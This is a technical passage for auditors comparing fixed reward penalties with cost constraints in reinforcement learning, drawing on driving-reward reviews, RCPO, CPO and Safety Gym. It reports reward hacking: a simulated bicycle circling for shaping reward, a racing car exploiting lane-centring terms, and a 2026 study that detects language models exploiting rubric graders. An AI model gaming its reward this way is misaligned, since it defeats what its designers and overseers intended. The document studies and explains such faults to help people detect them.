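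Training can also make the policy itself settle. One method from Ding and colleagues adds a small bonus for choosing actions randomly and a small term that restrains the multiplier. In the patrol task, such a bonus breaks the tie at weights of 1 in favour of choosing each move with probability 1/2, which happens to be the compliant policy. Ding and colleagues prove, for discounted rewards, that the latest policy approaches the best constrained one, up to an approximation error when a function approximator represents the policy. Setting the requirement slightly stricter than the true one can then remove the remaining violation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the latest policy converges for any number of constraints, given exact knowledge of each policy's value. Auditors should probably prefer a settled policy where one is available, because they can test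 it without the multiplier.

### The argument about accountability

An auditor who is told that the patrol robot trained with weights of 1 and 1 learns nothing about how it patrols. The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to how much the robot's best policy changes. Raising both weights from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the best policy unchanged, but raising both from 0.99 to 1.01 replaces it with a completely different one.

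In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use this sort of observation to argue against fixed penalties throughout deep learning, which includes training a robot's policy. They argue that a stated level is a claim about the model that is either true or false, so people can check it, report it and contest it. Raising the level relaxes the requirement openly, while lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning. In one of their examples, developers require a language model to produce no unsafe responses, but it ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, and nobody recorded that trade.

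The disguise works because tuning a coefficient is routine. One search for a coefficient that would set half of a network's parameters to zero took seven full training runs. Another run with a lower coefficient would hardly stand out in such a series.

They also give a minimal example in which a fixed penalty does even worse than in the patrol task. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit, such as 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which respects the limit but gives cos x its largest value. At c = 1 the two ends tie for the minimum, and π/6 is still not a minimum. In the patrol task, the compliant policy is at least among the tied optima, because a policy can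 mix two behaviours at random, whereas x must have a single value.

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained training has its own difficulties. Plain multiplier updates also fail to converge on the cosine problem, and they find the answer only with a damping term that someone has to tune. More generally, training may oscillate or diverge, and the algorithm has to estimate the constraints from small samples of data. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. They reply that penalties have the same problems, which is true but does little to reassure an auditor.

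They also concede that a penalty is better for a soft preference with no meaningful threshold, and that fixed penalties are convenient and often good enough. But they say convenience doesn't justify softening a requirement that is meant to be non-negotiable.

A developer could train the robot with a penalty, publish "at least a third of the time in each region" in a separate document, and invite the auditor to test the finished robot against it. That would answer the first two audit questions about as well as a cost limit would. It would also meet the objection from Ramirez and colleagues, who accept that the level a penalised model reaches can be measured but object that there is no stated level to compare it with. The constrained formulation has the advantage of putting the level in the training configuration, where the developer cannot leave it out and where changing it leaves a trace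 if old versions are kept. This is a sensible argument about incentives, but Ramirez and colleagues offer no evidence on whether auditors actually catch more relaxations this way.

### When a large enough penalty does the job

A fixed penalty gives exactly the right policy for one important class of requirements. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers failure states, which a system must never enter, such as the bottom of a staircase for the patrol robot. From some other states, failure is unavoidable. The remaining states, from which the system can avoid failure forever, form the viability kernel.

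They show that the penalty has a finite threshold if failure follows within a bounded time after the system leaves the viability kernel. Above that threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever that is possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Leaving the kernel can bring only a limited amount of extra reward before failure, and the penalty arrives within a known time, so discounting can shrink it only so far. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving worse than the worst that can happen inside. Any larger penalty has the same effect, so the designer doesn't have to hit an exact value, unlike with the patrol weights.

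The threshold can be large. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time unless it is parked at the far end, and a badly designed reward gives it 1 per unit of time while it is falling. It breaks when it hits the ground. With the example's settings, the penalty for breaking has to exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time. If the fall lasts five units, the penalty has to exceed about 295, because a short-sighted agent heavily discounts a penalty that far off. The threshold also depends on the task reward, as it did in the warehouse.

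Others have found similar thresholds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows that a large enough penalty for failure makes every safe action score higher than every unsafe one, if unsafe actions lead to failure within a bounded number of steps. In a small example in *ROSARL* (2023), a penalty of 1 for entering the unsafe state is too low, and the agent heads there to avoid being penalized for staying where it is. The penalty needed to prevent this grows with the size of the problem.

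Massiani and colleagues' theorem covers only deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They expect it to extend to systems with random disturbances as long as there are states from which the system can avoid failure whatever happens. A robot among people who may walk into it has no such states, and they expect penalties to do harm there. The proof also needs exact values for every state. A neural network only approximates these values, and the researchers call it an important open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. The penalty threshold is often impossible to compute in practice, so an auditor who reads a penalty of 500 cannot tell whether it is enough.

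The theorem also fails once the requirement allows some risk. In the paper's counterexample, an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns a reward of 1 but causes failure. Under the stated risk limit, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. The agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability scores equally well. No fixed penalty singles out the best policy, which is the same problem as with the patrol robot, even though the paper otherwise defends penalties.

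### Adding the running total to the state

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) makes penalties more effective by letting the agent see its accumulated cost. The method subtracts λD from a run's return only if the run's total cost D exceeds the limit. The agent can therefore become more careful as it approaches the limit, which a policy that sees only its present surroundings cannot do.

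With an infinite λ, the best policy keeps every run within the limit. A finite λ can also be enough to satisfy weaker requirements. To keep the probability of exceeding a limit d at or below δ, it suffices that

λ ≥ (best return without any limit − best return with every run within the limit) / (δ·d)

If those returns differ by 20, the limit is 2 and δ is 1%, then λ has to be at least 1,000. A similar bound exists for a limit on expected cost. These bounds guarantee compliance, but the policy may be more cautious than necessary and get a lower return. Calculating the bound also requires the best return with and without the limit, and a developer who knew those would already have solved most of the problem.

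Jiang and colleagues have a stronger result for a slightly different penalty. The trained policy is the best one for *some* limit on the probability of exceeding d, but the designer sets that limit only indirectly, by choosing λ, which is what Ramirez and colleagues object to. The theorem doesn't supply a coefficient for a limit chosen by a regulator. All of these results concern finite runs and optimal policies. In practice, Jiang and colleagues' algorithm multiplies λ by 0.95 whenever none of the recent runs has exceeded d, down to a floor that the developer may need to tune for each environment. A falling coefficient in the training log is therefore normal, and an auditor couldn't take it as a sign that someone had relaxed the rule.

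Fixed weights would also work for the patrol robot if its reward could depend on a running count of its steps in each region. Suppose each shift lasts 600 steps and the robot must spend at least 200 of them in R1 and 200 in R2. It earns 1 for each step in R0, and at the end of the shift it loses 2 for every step by which either R1 or R2 falls short of 200. Each missing step frees at most one step for R0, so the robot gains at most 1 and loses 2. The best policy therefore spends exactly 200 steps in each region. The earlier result that no fixed weights work applies to rewards that depend only on the robot's current location.

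Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation itself, so their criticism doesn't apply to this kind of penalty, which also puts the level, 200, into the reward. But the auditor still can't ignore the coefficient. If someone lowers it from 2 to 0.5 and leaves the 200 unchanged, the robot gains 1 and loses 0.5 for each step it diverts from a region, and it will spend half of every shift in R0.

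A fixed penalty and a constraint therefore give the same result for a ban on a failure the robot can always avoid, and for a limit every run must meet when the agent can see its running total, provided that the penalty is large enough and training finds the best policy. They also give the same result when a single policy is best at the optimal multiplier. They give different results when a requirement tolerates a set amount of harm or neglect on average and the best policy has to mix behaviours to use up exactly that amount. In principle, "never drive down the stairs" is safe to express as a penalty, but "at most one contact per thousand trips" generally isn't. An auditor who finds that a claim of the second kind relies on a fixed coefficient should ask for test results before examining the coefficient.

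## Nineteen studies of self-driving cars and the faults in their rewards

An auditor who finds a collision penalty of 500 in a reward function often can't tell whether it is large enough. But a reward function is a written formula, so anyone with the full details of the task can work out how it scores a crash, a parked car or a safe arrival. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars. Like auditors, they examined rewards that other people had designed and applied the same written tests to each.

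### What the publications left out

Knox and colleagues collected all 13 papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, then added six from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten of these 19 as "focus papers", a choice they describe as arbitrary, and tried to reconstruct each task completely.

To score a trip, a reader needs the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the duration of a time step. The step duration matters because many driving rewards accrue at every step. A bonus of 0.1 per step adds 1 point a second at ten steps a second and 3 points a second at thirty steps a second.

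Only one of the ten focus papers described all of this thoroughly. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors, who did not always know. One highway-driving paper's first author could not say how much simulated time a step covered or how long the track was in kilometres, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps a second and a trip of 1 km. Without the authors' help, an auditor could have reconstructed only one of the ten tasks. Proposals such as Reward Reports aim to close this gap in documentation.

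### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues call their tests sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault. They treat failing any of the last four as a warning that the reward needs a closer look.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
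| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two trips in the opposite order from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a collision rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward encourages | One case, from a racing game |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
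| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until agents perform well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the task | 9 of 10 |

Most engineers work by trial and error. The designer of a reward chooses some weights, trains an agent, watches it drive and adjusts the weights until the driving looks good. The final weights suit one learning algorithm, one training duration and one set of test roads, and nobody knows how they will work if any of these change. A loosened safety requirement is also hard to notice, since lowering the collision weight looks like routine tuning.

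### Paying for a way of driving

Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbook rule that a reward should measure outcomes, and the agent should learn how to achieve them. Reaching the destination and colliding are outcomes. Keeping to the middle of the lane is a way of driving that usually goes with good outcomes, so rewarding it is shaping.

Telling the two apart takes some judgement. One of the two arguable cases rewards a car for keeping right when the lane is free, which is the law in some US states and only a habit in others. The clear cases include rewards for steering straight and for overtaking, and a penalty for having the turn signal on. It is usually easy to think of a situation where such a term discourages good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes also penalizes the car for moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

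Eight of the 13 publications with clear shaping were focus papers. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or argued that the shaping was harmless, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

A way to guarantee harmlessness had existed since 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the destination. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

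F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, with discounting, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens on a trip of any length. If the potential of the final state is 0, or if the run never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every trip from the same starting point therefore loses Φ(s₀) whatever the car does, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best.

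A penalty for each time step the car spends away from the middle of the lane does not cancel in this way, because the total grows the longer the car stays off-centre. A potential-based version would subtract reward when the car drifts out and add the same amount back when it returns, so swerving round a pedestrian would bring no net penalty over the whole trip.

Shaping that doesn't cancel out over a loop can reward an agent for going round in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without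 discounting, it can collect more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal. If the shaping instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, moving back loses an extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way that the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues prefer the word "loophole", because "hacking" implies that the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula. They found no loophole this blatant in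 the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had removed any that the designers noticed. The one they found came from a racing game, where the reward shaping kept the car in the middle of the track even when another line was faster.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse for changes that aren't potential-based, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any such change may lead to a policy that is worse under the original reward. Other shaping terms may still be harmless, but the designer has to justify them for the particular task.

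Potential-based shaping is closer to advice than to a change of task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potentials. It may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in speed, although the potential-based terms were much more robust to changes of scale. Designers who want faster training therefore have little reason to adopt it, but an auditor can confirm from the code whether a shaping term has the right form. Such shaping is "safe" only in the sense that it leaves the best policy unchanged, so if the original reward favours crashing, the shaped one does too.

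### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone prefers the second trip. Knox and colleagues calculated both trips' scores for nine of the ten focus papers; in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score.

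A reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and multiplies collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1, by −0.00002. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues calculate a score of 1,003 for a safe arrival, 501 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. By their reading of the formula, the damage penalty for destroying the car equals the reward for rolling forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash halfway lowers the score mainly because it ends the trip before the car can collect the points for the second half.

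Another reward, published by Jianyu Chen and two co-authors in 2019, subtracts 10 points for a collision and 0.1 points for every tenth of a second. Standing still for ten seconds therefore loses as many points as a collision, so a car that has to wait behind an obstacle would soon score higher by hitting it.

The order of two bad trips doesn't determine the best policy, so the fault is less serious than it sounds. Under the CARLA reward, a safe arrival still scores twice as much as a crash, so an agent that can arrive safely every time has no reason to crash. The wrong ordering matters when the agent can't arrive safely or hasn't learned how to, and an auditor has to assume that both will happen on real roads.

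### Reading a collision rate from a reward

For the two rewards that passed the second check, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the probability of a crash at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. Above that probability, staying parked scores higher.

Suppose that a completed trip earns 10, a collision costs 100 and staying parked earns 0. Assume also that a trip either reaches its destination or ends in a collision, and that a trip with a collision earns nothing for its progress. If the probability of a collision is q, driving and parking tie when

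10(1 − q) − 100q = 0

so q = 10/110 = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven scores higher by driving than by staying parked. The trip model matters a little here. If the car could continue after the collision and still earn its 10 points, the tie would be at exactly 10%.

If a crash is penalized ten times as much as a completed trip is rewarded, and staying parked scores zero, the reward function favours driving even when the car crashes on one trip in twelve. Few people would accept such a taxi, though the penalty may look strict. Knox and colleagues take the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally and convert it into kilometres per collision, which is easier to judge. Here, the two are equal at ten successful trips per crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 105 km per collision.

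They compare such figures with estimates for US drivers, including a rough estimate of one collision per 2,000 km or so for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. To put the tie at that rate, the collision penalty in the example would have to rise from 100 to about 2,000. Even that is a very lenient standard, because society doesn't accept drunk teenage driving.

None of the nine rewards met it. Seven had already failed by scoring a crash above parking. An eighth, for crossing intersections, takes away 10 points for a collision and pays 1 for a successful crossing, and its tie is at 0.11 km per collision. The strictest of the nine belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with speed:

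−1000 × (v² + 0.5)

where v is the speed in metres per second. At the system's average speed of about 1.35 m/s, a collision costs about 2,326 points. Yet its tie is at only 1.02 km per collision, which would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as the drunk teenagers have.

The figure is low despite the high penalty partly because the trips are only 40 metres long, so even 25 successful trips per collision add up to just 1 km. The car also loses a point for every second it stays parked, up to a time limit of 120 seconds. A limit of 60 seconds would move the tie to about 3.2 km per collision. The time limit was partly an assumption, since the original training did not treat it as the end of a trip. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would leave their qualitative results unchanged, and a factor of three makes little difference next to a factor of 2,000. But if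 a reward came close to the acceptable standard, an auditor would have to settle such details first.

The published arithmetic also mistakenly omits the speed term from the crash's score, giving −515.71 instead of about −2,342. Only the second figure produces the reported tie. Readers can find and correct this error because Knox and colleagues printed every step, which the designers of the rewards mostly had not done.

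One objection to a realistic penalty is that it could stop the agent from learning to drive. The agent crashes constantly early in training, so with a high penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low collision weight and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In the second case, an auditor would see the weight change in the training log and should check its final value.

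Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing the reward in money, which would make its weights easier to judge from the start. An auditor could then compare the collision penalty with public figures, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used as the value of a statistical life in 2020. Some outcomes are harder to convert into money. Knox and colleagues point out that penalties for breaking the law come as fines, lost time and sometimes prison.

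### What the formula cannot show about the car

Everything so far needs only a description of the task, so an auditor could do it before anyone trains an agent. This is an advantage of a written reward, because the auditor can find a missing term, a loop that earns reward repeatedly, or a collision penalty that is far too small while they are still easy to fix.

A trained agent may drive acceptably despite a poor reward, because its designers stopped training once the driving looked good, or badly despite an excellent reward, because it has learned too little. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the score the agent achieved under its own reward. Only three of the eight focus papers with shaping reported that score. The others mostly reported different measures, so readers couldn't tell how far the reward or the learning was to blame when the cars crashed.

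The indifference point isn't a safety limit either. In the example with 10 points for a trip, suppose the car can arrive without any risk, but a faster route would earn 11. The faster route scores higher as long as its collision probability is below 1/111, or about 0.9%. The car would then take an avoidable risk, even though that risk is far below the 9.1% at which parking would be better. As with the patrol robot, the formula lets the car trade safety for points when it should set a safety requirement.

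A reward also leaves no record once the car is on the road, because the car no longer needs it to choose its actions. In one of the focus papers, the car could not even calculate the reward on the road, because the desired speed is set from traffic lights and obstacles using information that the simulator supplies only during training. A relaxation of the reward is easy to measure, though, if the developer keeps old versions. Cutting the collision penalty in the example from 100 to 50 moves the tie from one collision in eleven trips to one in six, which anyone with both formulas can work out in a minute. But anyone is unlikely to make this comparison when rewards are habitually adjusted by trial and error.

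### Checking rewards by machine

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, examined a set of driving rewards that includes several from the earlier review, and found many of the same faults. Most add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules without a way to settle conflicts between them. Nine left out comfort. Some rewarded speed or distance in any direction, so a car could gain progress points while driving away from its destination. None strictly enforced a speed limit; they only penalised speeding according to how far the car exceeded the limit.

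Abouelazm and colleagues describe applying the eight checks as non-trivial, and consider it impractical to verify by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes a page of arithmetic, but nobody can check every trip a car might take for loopholes. They therefore call for an automatic framework and suggest building on software that generates dangerous traffic situations. But such software would expose faults in a trained agent's behaviour, so the auditor would lose the advantage of checking before training.

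Later work has automated the comparison of preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trips, the reward function ranks the same trips, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way and Q is the number that they rank in opposite ways. It runs from −1 to 1. In their driving example, a safe trip scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, which is a safe trip with probability 90% and a crash otherwise, has an expected score of 4. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above parking, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs agree, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

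Potential-based shaping also doesn't affect the score, nor should it, provided that the trips being compared start in the same place or have the same distribution of starting places. Otherwise, the leftover −Φ(s₀) differs between trips and can reverse their order.

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the score helps people. They showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions for an agent that must find food and water on a 16-square grid, and asked which reward matched an expert's ranking of trips. With only the formulas and the expert's ranking, the practitioners picked the reward that produced the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". With the score, the practitioners were right 93% of the time.

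This study was small, it tested practitioners rather than auditors, and its rewards were not about safety. But it provides direct evidence on a question that surveys of the field address only with arguments. If specialists struggle to read a reward for a world of 16 squares, an inspector is unlikely to do better with one for city traffic.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights themselves for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The spread among those five is what one would expect if one had succeeded and four had failed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score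 and 50 without. The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise a version of the score, and in the racing simulator *Gran Turismo 7* these captured different driving styles better than models trained with the usual method. A learned reward model may have no weights that a person can interpret, but an auditor can still feed it a crash and a parked car and compare the rewards it gives.

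The coefficient weights every pair of trips equally, which is a weakness in safety work. The expert in the landing study compared 148 pairs. If a driving reward matched an expert's ranking on 147 of 148 pairs but ranked a crash above parking in the last one, it would score about 0.99. An auditor should ask for the list of disagreements along with the score.

Comparisons of this kind don't require real trips. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models discuss a task, agree on a few measurable features and write code for them. A program then generates imaginary trips by drawing a random total for each feature, and picks the pairs whose ranking differs most among the remaining candidate rewards. A person or a language model chooses the better trip in each pair, and the program fits weights to the choices.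 Many of the imaginary trips could never happen, but a preference between them still gives information about the weights.

In tests on highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic rules, this produced rewards that matched the true one far better than rewards written directly by a language model. The direct approach often did no better with an extremely detailed description of the true reward than with none. So when a developer asks a language model to turn a safety policy into a reward, the formula may not match the text. The preferences in these tests came from a known reward function or a language model, so it is still unknown how well the method works with real people's choices.

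Another approach is to monitor for reward hacking during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about language models that learn from a grader with a written rubric.

The researchers add known biases to the training reward and compare that reward with scores from a second automatic judge that lacks those biases. If the training reward rises and the second judge's scores do not, the model is probably exploiting a bias. To validate the judge, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps by hand, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two researchers used the same rubric as the judge, so comparing their scores with the judge's cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. A car developer who compares a reward with collisions per kilometre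 has the same problem if the collision counter misses collisions with cyclists.

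## Robots trained under a cost limit

The reviews of driving rewards assessed written formulas. Robotics researchers have also trained the same simulated robots with fixed penalties and with cost limits, and measured how they behave.

### One coefficient, six robots

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) limited robots' average motor torque to 25% so that the robots could do their tasks without wearing out their motors. Their algorithm, RCPO, adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, as in the patrol example, but runs three learning processes at different speeds. The fastest trains a critic, a second network that estimates how much penalised reward will follow from each state. The policy learns more slowly, from the critic's estimates. The multiplier changes most slowly, so it stays nearly constant while the other two learn.

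The critic can only learn discounted sums, but the limit applies to a plain average. RCPO therefore trains the policy on a discounted penalty and adjusts the multiplier using the actual average. Tessler and colleagues prove that this converges to a policy within the limit, provided training on the discounted penalty can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

In a first test, a rover crosses a grid where the shorter routes pass more rocks, and it learns a safer route when the limit on its crash probability is stricter. The main test compares RCPO with four fixed coefficients (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) on six robots. These are the results for a coefficient of 0.1:

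| Robot | Torque, fixed 0.1 | Reward, fixed 0.1 | Torque, RCPO | Reward, RCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1,151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1,012.2 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

With the same penalty coefficient, the swimmer and the humanoid exceed the limit, the four-legged ant does well, and the half-cheetah earns nothing. Tessler and colleagues explain that robots that can earn a lot of reward need a larger coefficient. A large penalty early in training can also stop a robot from learning its task, as with the driving rewards.

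RCPO ended slightly above the 25% torque limit on three of the six robots, a result Tessler and colleagues call "near feasible". The walker met the limit without any penalty. With a coefficient of 0, it used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364, nearly six times what it earned under RCPO. The four coefficients tested were also so far apart that a finer search might have found a good one for each robot. The experiment is good evidence that a coefficient doesn't carry over from one robot to another, but weaker evidence that setting a limit makes a robot meet it.

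### How Constrained Policy Optimization takes a step

A multiplier reacts only after the policy has broken the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, since a factory robot that learns on the job could injure someone before it has finished learning. Their algorithm, CPO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
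2. Estimate from the batch how small changes to the network would alter the reward and the cost, and how far the present cost is from the limit.
3. Consider only new policies whose choices differ little from the current ones. This set is called the trust region, because the estimates are reliable only nearby.
4. Within that region, choose the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit.
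5. If no policy in the region is predicted to meet the limit, ignore the reward and reduce the cost as much as possible.
6. Shorten the step, if necessary, until the estimates from the batch satisfy the conditions.

In symbols, step 4 solves

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where x is the change to the network's parameters, g and b are the slopes of reward and cost, and c is the present cost minus the limit. H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's choices, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

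Suppose a policy has only two parameters and the trust region allows a step of length 0.2 in any direction. Raising either parameter raises the reward, but each unit added to the first also adds 10 to the cost. If the cost is 26 and the limit is 25, CPO has to lower the first parameter by 0.1. It can then raise the second by at most √(0.2² − 0.1²), or about 0.17. If the cost is 28, even a full step lowers it only to 26, so CPO uses the whole step to lower the cost, regardless of the reward.

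CPO recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every step, which avoids the lag of adjusting an old value. Its estimates can still be wrong, and its worst-case guarantee is loose, as the survey of constraint types showed. Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin by constraining the sum of the cost and a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. An auditor who finds such a margin should check whether the developer reports the cost with or without it.

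One of their tasks rewards a robot for running in a wide circle but requires it to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 1, the ant maximised reward and ran up massive costs. With a coefficient of 5 it kept the cost down and never learned to earn any reward. CPO approximately enforced the limit in every environment, without anyone choosing a coefficient. (The only other fixed coefficient they tried was 50, so a value between 1 and 5 might have worked.)

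They also tested a multiplier that adjusts gradually. With it, the robots usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. The ant stayed within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply because the multiplier had settled at a value that suited a slower robot. An auditor who tested the ant at iteration 300 would have learned little about how it would behave 50 iterations later.

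### Safety Gym and the case for a separate cost

Before OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in 2019, researchers tested their methods on different tasks, which made comparison difficult. *Safety Gym* gave them a common set of environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues describe 18 of these environments and nine simpler ones that test task performance alone. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising one path.

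Each environment gives a reward and a separate cost. The usual limit, which later benchmarks kept, is an average cost of 25 per episode. Where each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, this permits an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. The training average includes harm done while learning, which a test of the trained robot would miss.

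CPO unexpectedly performed worse than the simpler multiplier methods. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations. An auditor who relied on CPO's better theoretical guarantee would therefore have preferred the method that performed worse in the test.

Ray and colleagues argue for separating safety from reward mainly because nobody can calculate the right penalty coefficient from a safety requirement, or check before training whether a chosen coefficient will meet it. A fixed coefficient also does nothing to keep the robot safe while it learns, even if the final policy is safe.

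They discuss the objection that a cost function can be as wrong as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that designers can learn costs from human feedback, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture, without reporting an experiment to test it, that costs carry over better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both. If they are right, an auditor could use one contact test for many kinds of robot, while each new reward would need a fresh analysis like the one for driving.

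### Searching for weights or stating rates

RCPO and CPO each dealt with one requirement at a time, but most robots have several. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) measured how much harder having several requirements makes the search for penalty weights. Its agent, a prototype for video-game characters, must reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time.

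The researchers tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | All comply, and many also do the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | Two comply and do the task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None complies and does the task well |

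The alternative was to state the allowed rates and let training find the weights. The cost for each requirement is 1 on a step when the agent shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so a designer can write "at most 1% of steps on lava" without knowing the scale of the reward. An auditor can read that limit just as easily. But the limit is an average, and it allows ten steps on lava in every episode of 1,000 steps.

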